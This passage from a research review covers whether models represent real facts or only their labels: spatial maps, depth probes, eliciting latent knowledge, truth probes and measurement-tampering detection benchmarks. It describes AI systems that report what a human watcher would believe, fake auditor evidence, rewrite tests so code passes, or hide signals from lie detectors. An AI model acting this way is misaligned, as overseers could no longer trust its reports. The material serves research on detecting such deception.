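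P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*)[1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)],

where *g* is positive near the word's own season and negative half a year away. If the season is the only thing that makes the words appear together, averaging over the year gives

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*)P(*j*)[1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)].

How often two words occur together then depends only on their own frequencies and the gap between their seasons. For example, let *g*(*u*) = 0.6 cos(2π*u*/12), with *u* in months. Then *K*(*u*) = 0.18 cos(2π*u*/12). Two words with the same season occur together 18% more often than they would by chance, and two words with opposite seasons 18% less often.

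A table of these values for all twelve months has one main cosine pattern and one main sine pattern. Word vectors keep the strongest patterns and drop the rest. If we use the two patterns as coordinates, the months form a circle in the correct order. The same reasoning applies in two dimensions, where the patterns form maps in which position varies smoothly. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns for the American states in word vectors and in a large language model.

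They also deleted every direct co-occurrence of two months from the data for their word vectors. The circle remained, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still appear more often with some months than others. The season affects so many pairs of words that no single pair is essential. This makes the season much like one of John Wentworth's natural abstractions.

Co-occurrence counts reflect the seasons and geography, and a model can recover these hidden causes by compressing the counts. Barenholtz's results show that this takes less computation than many people assumed, but not that the resulting representation is of words rather than places.

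To separate those possibilities, we would need cases where the world and people's descriptions of it disagree. Reno, for example, is further west than Los Angeles, although many people would guess the opposite because Nevada is east of California. If writers' associations reflect that mistake, a map that follows the associations would put Reno too far east. Gurnee and Tegmark varied the text around a name, which changes the trace but not the place. Asking directly for the location made little difference, but putting random words before the name made the probes noticeably worse. The maps therefore only partly pass that test, and no one has yet tested them by changing the object while keeping its description fixed.

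### Depth and foreground in pictures

Image generators raise a similar problem, because there is usually no real scene behind the pictures they produce. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in a series of steps, guided by a caption. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on its activations to predict which parts of the finished picture would belong to the main object and how far away each part would appear. The probes did well even in the early steps, when a person would see little but noise in the unfinished picture. When the researchers edited the activations to shift the main object's region, the object moved in the finished picture.

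This result passes the intervention test and shows that the generator forms a rough layout before it fills in the details. It is weaker evidence that the generator represents distance in the world. Nobody could measure the depth of an imaginary room, so the depth labels are another network's estimates from the finished pictures. The generator was trained on pictures of real rooms and may well have learned something about real distances, but these labels can't show whether it did or whether it learned only how depth looks in a picture.

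El Banani and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, used photographs of real objects and scenes with known geometry. Probes could estimate depth quite well from a single photograph using the activations of DINOv2, a self-supervised network, or Stable Diffusion, but did worse with the caption-trained CLIP. They also compared photographs of the same thing from two angles. If a network represents a chair as a solid object, its activations for the left armrest should be similar from both angles. They often were when the angle changed a little, but matching parts by their activations became much less reliable when it changed a lot.

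Changing the viewpoint changes the sensory data but not the object. These networks therefore pass the test for small changes of angle but largely fail it for larger ones. Their depth estimates may come from cues within each picture, such as shading and relative size, rather than from a model of the room that stays the same as the camera moves. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the depth probes were trained and the matching used the activations directly. A trained probe might have found a more stable representation.

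Newer and larger networks don't always separate objects from backgrounds more clearly. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) examined *attention*, which determines how strongly a network draws on each part of a picture. In the smallest version of DINOv3, 76.7% of the attention in the last layer fell within the box around the bird in Waterbirds pictures. In a version with about 320 times as many weights, 57.7% did. The same trend appeared in all five families of self-supervised networks studied.

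The large networks still held information about the bird. They located objects better in earlier layers, and they described each part of a picture in more useful detail than the small networks did. To combine accurate location with this detail, the researchers cropped pictures around the places where a small network's attention was highest and gave the crops to a larger network. For a caption-trained network with no training on the task, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 46.9% to 64.5%. Attention maps aren't probes and the crops didn't edit any activations, so this work doesn't pass the intervention test. It does suggest that Chen and colleagues' basic finding about foreground extends to recent self-supervised networks, but that the last layer can be the wrong place to look for it.

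### Physics in video

In video, objects can disappear from view and come back. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network trained to predict its own activations for hidden parts of a video instead of the missing pixels. The test was borrowed from research on babies, who look longer at events that surprise them. Each pair of videos included a possible one and an impossible one, in which, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen came down. On one standard set of such pairs, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video 98% of the time. A network that predicted pixels performed close to chance.

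While the screen is up, the current frame looks the same whether or not the ball is behind it. V-JEPA's predictions must therefore depend on earlier frames, like those of a vault network that tracks the diamond while a guard blocks the view. This is a good result on the test that changes the object and holds a trace fixed, although the researchers measured surprise and didn't identify or edit the internal state responsible. V-JEPA was also much weaker at events in which objects interact, such as collisions.

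The comparison with pixel prediction fits the theory that predicting activations lets a network ignore unpredictable detail. But the pixel predictor's error may have been a poor measure of what the network represented. An error in a carpet's texture can add more to the total than a missing ball does, so the network might have represented the ball even if the ball's absence did not noticeably raise its error.

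*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about video generators trained on simulations of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. The generators continued familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly but made large errors with speeds and sizes outside their training range, and making the networks bigger didn't fix this. The paper concludes that the generators were copying the most similar training cases instead of applying general laws. Colour had the most influence on which cases they copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

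In one experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. Given a blue ball, the generator tended to turn it into a blue square as it moved. This error is understandable because colour and shape were completely correlated in training. The generator had learned about the right object but relied on its colour instead of its shape. The failures at new speeds are harder to explain, because constant motion follows the same simple rule at every speed.

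These generators were trained on small artificial worlds, so we can't infer from their errors how often today's much larger ones copy. When the training videos contained more combinations of objects and movements, the smaller generators produced far fewer impossible events in new combinations. Random walks improved the taxi models similarly, by including situations that efficient journeys left out.

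## Learning the fact or learning what the labeller would say

People who label data are part of the measuring equipment. Someone watching the vault on a screen reports "present" or "absent" and, like a camera, misses some things. A network trained on these reports might learn either what is in the vault or what the watcher would say. The difference matters most for the network that predicts video, because it may already represent a theft that nobody watching could notice.

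### Two reporters with the same answers

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the *reporter*, to find out what the predictor represents. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computations but answers questions about the vault instead of producing frames. They call the problem of getting correct answers from the reporter *eliciting latent knowledge*. The knowledge is latent because it is in the activations but doesn't appear in the predicted video.

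People have to supply the training answers, and they can do so reliably only in simple cases. Engineers would therefore let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious, and have people label the results. They would then hope that the reporter still answered correctly when a more capable system carried out plans that no person could follow.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, but none for the diamond's location.

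A *direct translator* finds the points that contain the diamond, checks whether they are inside the vault, and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the proposed actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer. In the training cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a stronger system later swaps the diamond for a fake that no person would notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

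This is complete correlation again, but labels that break it are harder to find. Suppose a trusted operator tampers with the camera in a way that other people would miss, then labels the recording correctly. A reporter that imitates an ordinary watcher would get this case wrong, but one that imitates a tireless watcher, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get it right. Even that reporter would miss a trick that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

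Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case where it fails, even if that case is unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, and it might still work in most cases. For example, an owner who worries only about human thieves might do very well with the operator's labels.

### Which reporter is simpler

If both reporters fit the labels, something else has to favour the direct translator. One proposal is a *regulariser*, an extra term in the loss that penalises complicated reporters. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault, while the direct translator needs only rules connecting a few human concepts to the predictor's activations, perhaps just a single weight if one activation already tracks the diamond.

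The counterexample is a very large predictor. A simulation of a person is equally complicated whatever predictor it works with, but translation can become harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor describes the room in terms of atoms or fields, the translator needs a long chain of rules to get from those to objects. Beyond some predictor size, the simulator would be simpler than the direct translator, and the penalty would favour it. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic. If large predictors keep accessible concepts of ordinary objects, as the natural abstraction hypothesis implies, the direct translator could stay simpler at any size.

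*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents penalising computation time as more promising. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to reason through each case as a person would. The penalty only helps if the training questions are hard enough to make a person's reasoning slow, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one approach that uses pairs of predicted futures with identical video. In one future the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera. The predictor also receives the proposed actions, so its internal state can differ between the two futures. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. We could therefore reward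 reporters whose answers change when the internal state changes but the video doesn't.

A simulator can earn this reward by choosing randomly whenever the video leaves a person unsure. It can treat the predictor's state as a random number and use it to pick one of the possibilities the person would consider. Its answers then vary from one future to the next without depending on the diamond. Rewarding variety isn't enough, because checking that the answers vary with the diamond requires the correct labels that were missing in the first place.

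### Mistakes and noise in the labels

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes. Mistakes favour the human simulator, because it makes the same ones and so matches the label, while the direct translator's correct answer counts as an error.

Yudkowsky argues, in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, that this is the normal situation. People who rate or label things make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors. This holds for any learning method, because the errors come from the people giving the answers. The claim is hard to dispute for the best possible predictor, but it doesn't establish whether a real network, with limited data and a good concept of the diamond already available, would learn to predict the errors.

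Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* relies on that gap. Wentworth agrees that labels are always a stand-in for what people want, and that most training objectives are bad enough that a network would quickly learn the difference. But if the labels are so noisy that they fit both the thing itself and the process that produced the labels, a network that already has a simple concept of the thing can score well by using it as "a proxy for our proxy". Training may then never replace that concept with a model of the labellers, even though such a model would score slightly better.

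The labels have to be good enough to point to the right concept but too poor to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth warns that this range of label quality "may not even exist". For learning human values, Wentworth estimates a 10 to 20% chance of success if self-supervised training has already produced a simple internal version of those values, and about 10% overall. A diamond is a much easier concept to learn than human values, so the odds for the vault could be better.

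An invented example shows what the window depends on. Of the 1,000 nights from earlier, 900 have a real diamond, 95 have an empty pedestal and five have a false image. The watcher labels each night from the screen but presses the wrong button at random on a fraction *ε* of nights. Suppose training selects the concept with the lowest score, which is the number of labels it predicts wrongly plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty is 0 for "always present", 18 for "there is a diamond" and 28 for "what the watcher would say".

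The diamond concept differs from the watcher's judgement only on the five nights with a false image. Compared with the watcher concept, it therefore gets an average of

5(1 − 2*ε*)

more labels wrong per 1,000 nights. It gets 90(1 − 2*ε*) fewer wrong than "always present" does. Dividing the differences in the charges by these rates gives the range of dataset sizes for which the diamond concept has the lowest total.

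| Random slips | Diamond concept wins from (nights) | Until (nights) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The window does exist in this example, but noise only moves it to larger datasets. It always closes at ten times the size at which it opens. If false images were half as common, it would cover about twice the range of sizes, and if there were none, it would never close. Real training doesn't follow such a neat rule, but the example suggests that removing the watcher's systematic mistakes would help more than adding random ones, and that collecting more labels of the same kind could eventually make things worse.

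Wentworth worries mainly that the people running the experiments would try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what they wanted. This selection would also favour systems that only appeared to work.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the difficulty, we could try to find a network's concept of truth without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for language models. The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

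The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself is less of a clue. A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

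[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second part penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. A perfect probe would have the same loss if it swapped true and false, so someone still has to decide which of its two labels means true.

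Burns and colleagues tested the method by putting several wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least for this model, the probe didn't simply follow the output. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so their results don't test this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions cats, with a value of 1 or 0. Set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first part of the loss is then

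[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0.

One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second part is also 0. Every such property reaches the lowest possible loss, and which one the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

They then showed that this happens in practice. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic experiment, they added a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

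Alice stands in for the labeller here, so this looks like a human simulator. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end. It would then be detecting a pattern in the text rather than a representation of anyone's opinion.

Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. In the prompt's examples, Alice labelled texts by topic correctly, except for those about companies, which she always mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic, so the result is suggestive but doesn't hold across unsupervised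 methods.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with better methods. A language model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs, and a person's beliefs follow much the same logical rules as the truth. Stricter consistency tests might exclude some of these people's beliefs, because most people contradict themselves somewhere, but they wouldn't exclude a mistaken theory that is coherent.

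A later method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. It also depends on prominence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests the method on an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method predicted this reader's choices no better than chance, because nothing made the preference stand out. Consistency is weak evidence of truth in people's labels too, since five people recruited for a different task in the same study gave labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set.

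### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, went back to using labels but controlled when the model's output was wrong. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models by training each of eight language models separately on each of 12 tasks.

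"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tested probes on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The researchers trained the probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer is always the one the model will accept, and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in score between following Bob and following the truth, and 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead.

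On the harder test, CCS recovered only 54%. When the researchers trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones it was supposed to help with, the figure fell to 15%. But CCS probes rarely followed the model's output, which is an advantage over probes that may or may not follow it, depending on the layer.

These results show that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. They don't fully separate the truth from a person's opinion, because Alice is always right, so a probe that tracked "what Alice would say" would also have passed. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the output when the researchers tested them on Alice's questions. The models therefore seem to represent both characters' answers, whichever of them the text mentions. If so, a probe trained on a mistaken labeller's answers might find the labeller's version just as easily as the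 true one.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* used multiple-choice questions in a similar way. The method finds the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect options, then picks the option that stands out most in that direction. In eight models instructed to answer against what they knew, it picked the right answer 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions the models didn't know the answers to, it was right 28 to 40% of the time.

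This study also tested whether the model uses the information. Adding the direction to the activations for a wrong option made one model, Gemma-2-9b, choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is modest, but it is better evidence than decoding alone. A model trained to hide the signal can defeat the method. Since an informed person would also choose the correct option, the results again do not show whether the direction stands for truth or for the answer informed people give.

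### Whether truth probes work on new statements

If a model had one general representation of truth, a probe trained on geography should also work on arithmetic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on several datasets and tested each on the others. Most failed to transfer. The probes' directions also differed, and most pairs had a *cosine similarity* below 0.5 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The paper describes these pairs as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost perpendicular.

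The failure to transfer is more convincing than the cosine result. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so a pair with a cosine of 0.4 would have a good deal in common. Two probes can also have quite different weights and still produce similar outputs if the activations are correlated.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at each layer of a model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they scored nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well.

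A probe that accepts "Paris is not in France" is probably detecting that Paris and France belong together, which is perfectly correlated with truth on sentences without "not". The early layers seem to represent this association between words, a proxy for truth, and something closer to truth seems to appear only after further processing. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would have no reason to prefer the middle layers.

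*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that the direction for affirmative statements and the more general truth direction become more consistent as models become more capable. This fits the idea that better predictors develop more unified concepts. It doesn't show what the unified concept is, because a general sense of what educated people accept would also apply to many topics and work for negated statements.

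### Truth, consensus and plausibility

Most statements that researchers use to train truth probes are either true, widely believed and plausible, or none of the three. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) separated some of these properties in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to test CCS and other unsupervised methods, along with probes trained on easy questions with known answers.

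In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Equally irrelevant changes in style had much less effect. Adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2.

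Another test used public statements about politics that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Each statement also had a label for its political leaning, which was unrelated to its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning more closely than the fact-checkers' verdict. This was also true of the probe trained on correct answers to easy questions about which of two numbers was larger.

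These are the clearest signs that such methods can track something other than truth, but a political leaning isn't a consensus. Checking a politician's claim is also hard for a small language model without the evidence, so some of the probes may have tracked political leaning because the activations contained little information about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues add that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because people would rely on these methods precisely when they had no correct answers to compare with.

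*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) dealt with plausibility more directly. The researchers asked a very small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the rest contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument it hadn't trained on, had a 96% chance of ranking a valid conclusion above an invalid one. A comparison of the words in the premises and conclusion scored 76%, so plausible wording explained part of the probe's success. But the probe still scored 90% when the invalid conclusions used essentially the same words as the valid ones in a different order.

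Most of this information was available in the model's output scores. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with 89% success, but "yes" always scored higher. Shifting the threshold for answering "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Before concluding that a probe has found hidden knowledge, we should therefore check whether a small correction to the model's output recovers the same information.

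Villuri and colleagues then removed plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Every false position is the true end of another ant's path, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 50%. A probe on the model's activations scored 70% with short paths and only 58% with long ones. These results are much weaker than the usual ones for truth probes, but they are much harder to explain unless the model partly calculates where the ant is.

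### A design that would separate them

Nobody holds a mistaken opinion about the ant, so this task can't separate truth from what people believe. We could change that by adding three watchers. Suppose the ant moves three squares left and two up, two of the watchers leave, and the ant then moves one square right. It is now at (−2, 2), but most of the watchers would say (−3, 2).

| Proposed position | True | Most watchers would agree |
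|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | yes | no |
| (−3, 2) | no | yes |
| (1, −1) | no | no |

Researchers would train a probe only on stories in which every watcher stays to the end, so that truth and consensus always match. They would then test it on stories like this one. A probe that tracks the truth should accept only the first position, and one that tracks the consensus should accept only the second. Each position should appear equally often in every row across the stories, so that a probe cannot succeed by tracking plausibility. The stories should also sometimes include a single character's stated opinion, chosen at random, and some of the proposed statements should contain "not".

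A probe's failure is informative only if the model can do the task. The researchers could check this by training a second probe with correct labels on stories in which the watchers leave early. If this probe succeeds and the original one matches the watchers' beliefs, the model represents the ant's true position but the original training found something else. If both fail, the model may not represent the true position. Copying the relevant activations from one story to another would then show whether the model's answers depend on the ant's position or on the watchers' beliefs.

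The same stories could test the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Researchers could have the watchers label the stories, then vary how often they leave early, how often they make random mistakes, and how many stories they label. If the example with the complexity penalties is roughly right, networks should start to predict the watchers' labels instead of the facts once the data include enough early departures, and random mistakes should only delay this change.

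A result about ants would still concern facts that follow from the text. Medical images offer a test closer to the original question, because some patients have both a radiologist's opinion and a biopsy. Researchers could train a network on cases where the two agree, then see which one its output matches where they differ. But doctors mostly order biopsies after suspicious scans, so few of the disagreements would be tumours that radiologists had missed.

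## Detecting tampered measurements from a model's internal states

A vault with several sensors provides evidence that the truth probes didn't have, because the sensors' readings can contradict each other. If a thief fakes one camera's feed but forgets another's, anyone can tell that something is wrong without knowing where the diamond is. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector trained on failed attempts like this one can recognise successful ones.

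*Measurement tampering* means making several measurements indicate an outcome that did not occur. For example, a programming system might rewrite the tests its code has to pass instead of fixing the code. In the benchmark, a language model reads a description of events and learns to predict what the measurements will show, including when they are false. The task is to turn this model into a detector of whether the outcome occurred, without any correct labels for the cases where tampering is possible.

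### How the benchmark scores a detector

Each dataset has two parts. The *trusted* set contains cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement matches the truth. In the *untrusted* set, some measurements are false, and the detectors aren't told which. Roger and colleagues know the truth in every case but use it mainly for scoring. When all the measurements in a case are positive, it is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

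The score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues also used for X-rays. Here it is the chance that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Suppose a detector gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one real and one fake positive, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

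### A vault made of code

In the simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short computer program, and it starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and then a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault so that it always reports a high shine and prints "Diamond". The robber then takes the real diamond.

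The researchers wrote 29 templates for actions that never produce a false positive reading and 76 for actions that can. The 5,000 trusted training examples use only the first kind, and the diamond is still there in half of those examples. The 20,000 untrusted examples use both kinds.

| Measurements | Diamond | Untrusted examples |
|---|---|---:|
| All positive | present | 8,000 |
| All positive | gone | 2,000 |
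| All negative | gone | 7,000 |
| Mixed | almost always gone | 3,000 |

A model that predicted the measurements perfectly would give the same output for all 10,000 examples in the first two rows, so its output would have an AUROC of 0.5. The trusted labels don't distinguish "the diamond is in the vault" from "all the measurements are positive" either, because the two agree on all 5,000 trusted examples, another case of complete correlation.

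We can't tell from a high score whether a detector represents the diamond or detects tampering, because the test leaves out the cases where the two kinds of detector would disagree. In these cases, the diamond stays in the vault but a measurement would have been positive without it, for example because someone has also added shiny glass. Such cases make up half of the generated data. Roger and colleagues keep them for training but reasonably exclude them from the test, because a detector of tampering would be as useful for their purpose as a detector of diamonds.

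### Stories, edited texts and faulty functions

In the second dataset, GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. In some, the system plans to fool the auditor with a fake bank website and forged transactions. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and checking the transactions. GPT-4 also judged whether the money would really be in the account, and its answer is treated as the truth, so a perfect detector is one that agrees with GPT-4.

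The third dataset is deliberately artificial. The model reads a passage and a list of rules for editing it, and the question is whether the condition in the last rule holds. If it does, the edit adds joy, confident predictions and a hidden reference to a film. Three measurements check whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Other rules can add similar content, so all three can be positive even if the last rule never applied.

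In the fourth dataset, the task is to judge whether a computer function is correct, and the measurements are the results of test cases. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted examples are functions of at most four lines. Nobody has interfered with the tests in this dataset, so its fake positives are closer to incorrect functions passing by luck than to tampering.

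### Building a detector without the truth

The main techniques start from a model that has already learned to predict the measurements. The most obvious one is to train a new probe on the trusted set and hope that the probe detects the diamond rather than the measurements. This resembles retraining the last layer of a bird classifier, except that there are no labelled examples in which the diamond and the measurements disagree.

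*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to tell untrusted examples with contradictory readings from trusted examples, leaving out untrusted examples whose readings all agree. If someone fakes the shine but forgets the hardness, the readings conflict, and the activations may contain signs of the attempt. A successful attempt may leave the same signs, in which case the probe will flag it even though its readings agree.

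*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. Untrusted positives include both real and fake cases, but the fake ones may look less like the trusted examples and so get more extreme scores. However, a real but unfamiliar case may also get an extreme score.

*Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about the measurements before training a probe on the trusted set. The researchers find the average difference between the activations for untrusted examples with all-positive readings and those for the rest. If *n* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replace each activation vector *z* with

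*z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩*n*,

where ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ is how far *z* extends along *n*.

It may seem that this would also erase the diamond, because most positives are real. An invented example with two activations shows why it need not. Let *A* be 1 if all the readings are positive, and let *D* be 1 if the diamond is there. In the code vault, the untrusted positives average *A* = 1 and *D* = 0.8, and both averages are about 0 for the rest. After we erase this direction, what remains is proportional to

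*D* − 0.8*A*.

This value is 0.2 for real positives, 0 for negatives and −0.8 for fake positives. The trusted set contains only real positives and negatives, so a probe trained on it gives higher scores to higher values and ranks the fake positives last. But if only 2% of the positives were fake, the value for real ones would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02, and a little noise could hide it. This fits the code vault result, where concept erasure beat the other techniques when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

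*Exclusion fine-tuning* adjusts the whole network instead of adding a probe. It uses all the data to train the network to predict each measurement, but leaves out the untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all the measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues hoped that this overall prediction would then depend on the network's representation of the diamond and not on its clues about tampering. On the code vault, the AUROC was 0.89. But leaving the untrusted positives out of all of the training gave 0.90, so the technique probably doesn't work for the reason they expected.

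### How well the detectors did

Roger and colleagues compared the detectors with two baseline models, one fine-tuned on the trusted labels and the other on the measurements. They also trained a probe on the correct labels to estimate the best score a detector could achieve.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Code vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
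| Stories | 0.92 | Evidence probe best, but far from the ceiling |
| Edited texts | 0.84 | Evidence probe best, but below the ceiling |
| Functions | 0.77 | No technique beats the baselines |

On the stories, some of the simpler methods scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked fake positives above real ones. They had learned a pattern from the trusted stories that was misleading in the untrusted ones. A probe trained on the correct labels was nearly perfect, so the model's internal states did contain the information needed to distinguish real positives from fake ones.

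For the code vault, the researchers write in their results section that none of the techniques comes close to the probe with correct labels, but in their summary table they say that four do. That probe's score isn't a firm ceiling either, because the probe did better when they trained it in steps 16 times larger than usual. It is more useful to ask what a given AUROC would mean for someone who relied on the detector.

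If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of the same width, and we set the cut-off to block 95% of the fake ones, the AUROC determines what share of real positives we would block by mistake. The table shows this share for the evidence probe, using Roger and colleagues' AUROCs as Daniels and colleagues cite them, and those Daniels and colleagues got when they reran the probe in 2025.

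| Evidence probe | AUROC | Real positives blocked by mistake (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code vault, 2023 | 0.95 | 25 |
| Code vault, 2025 | 0.985 | 8 |
| Stories, 2023 | 0.86 | 55 |
| Stories, 2025 | 0.961 | 20 |

So even an AUROC of 0.95 could mean many false alarms. The difference between the two runs is large. Daniels and colleagues suspect it comes from small differences in how the measurement predictors were trained, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones.

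A user would still have to choose the cut-off without knowing which positives are fake. Roger and colleagues did this on the code vault by fitting two bell curves to the scores and treating the lower one as the fake positives. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. They expect this to be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could form several clusters.

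The evidence probe may have failed on the functions because contradictory readings there usually come from ordinary bugs, as when a function passes four tests and fails a fifth. The edited texts have a similar problem, but in the code vault and the stories, contradictory readings rarely have an innocent cause. The models also predicted the measurements less well on the two harder datasets, so we can't be sure which problem mattered more.

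### What the best probe has learned

The detectors did about as well on the code vault when the programs used kinds of action that the researchers had left out of training. This is some evidence that the detectors had found a general representation of tampering. But they also did about as well when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. Roger and colleagues infer that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data rather than using knowledge of code. A model that relies on such patterns might not represent what is in the list.

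In a variant of the stories, the researchers added a passage that told the model whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The evidence probe then failed, because it could succeed in training by detecting whether the auditor *would find evidence* of tampering. The auditor finds none in the successful attempts that the probe was supposed to catch. The probe had in effect become a human simulator. Training a whole model on the same task worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

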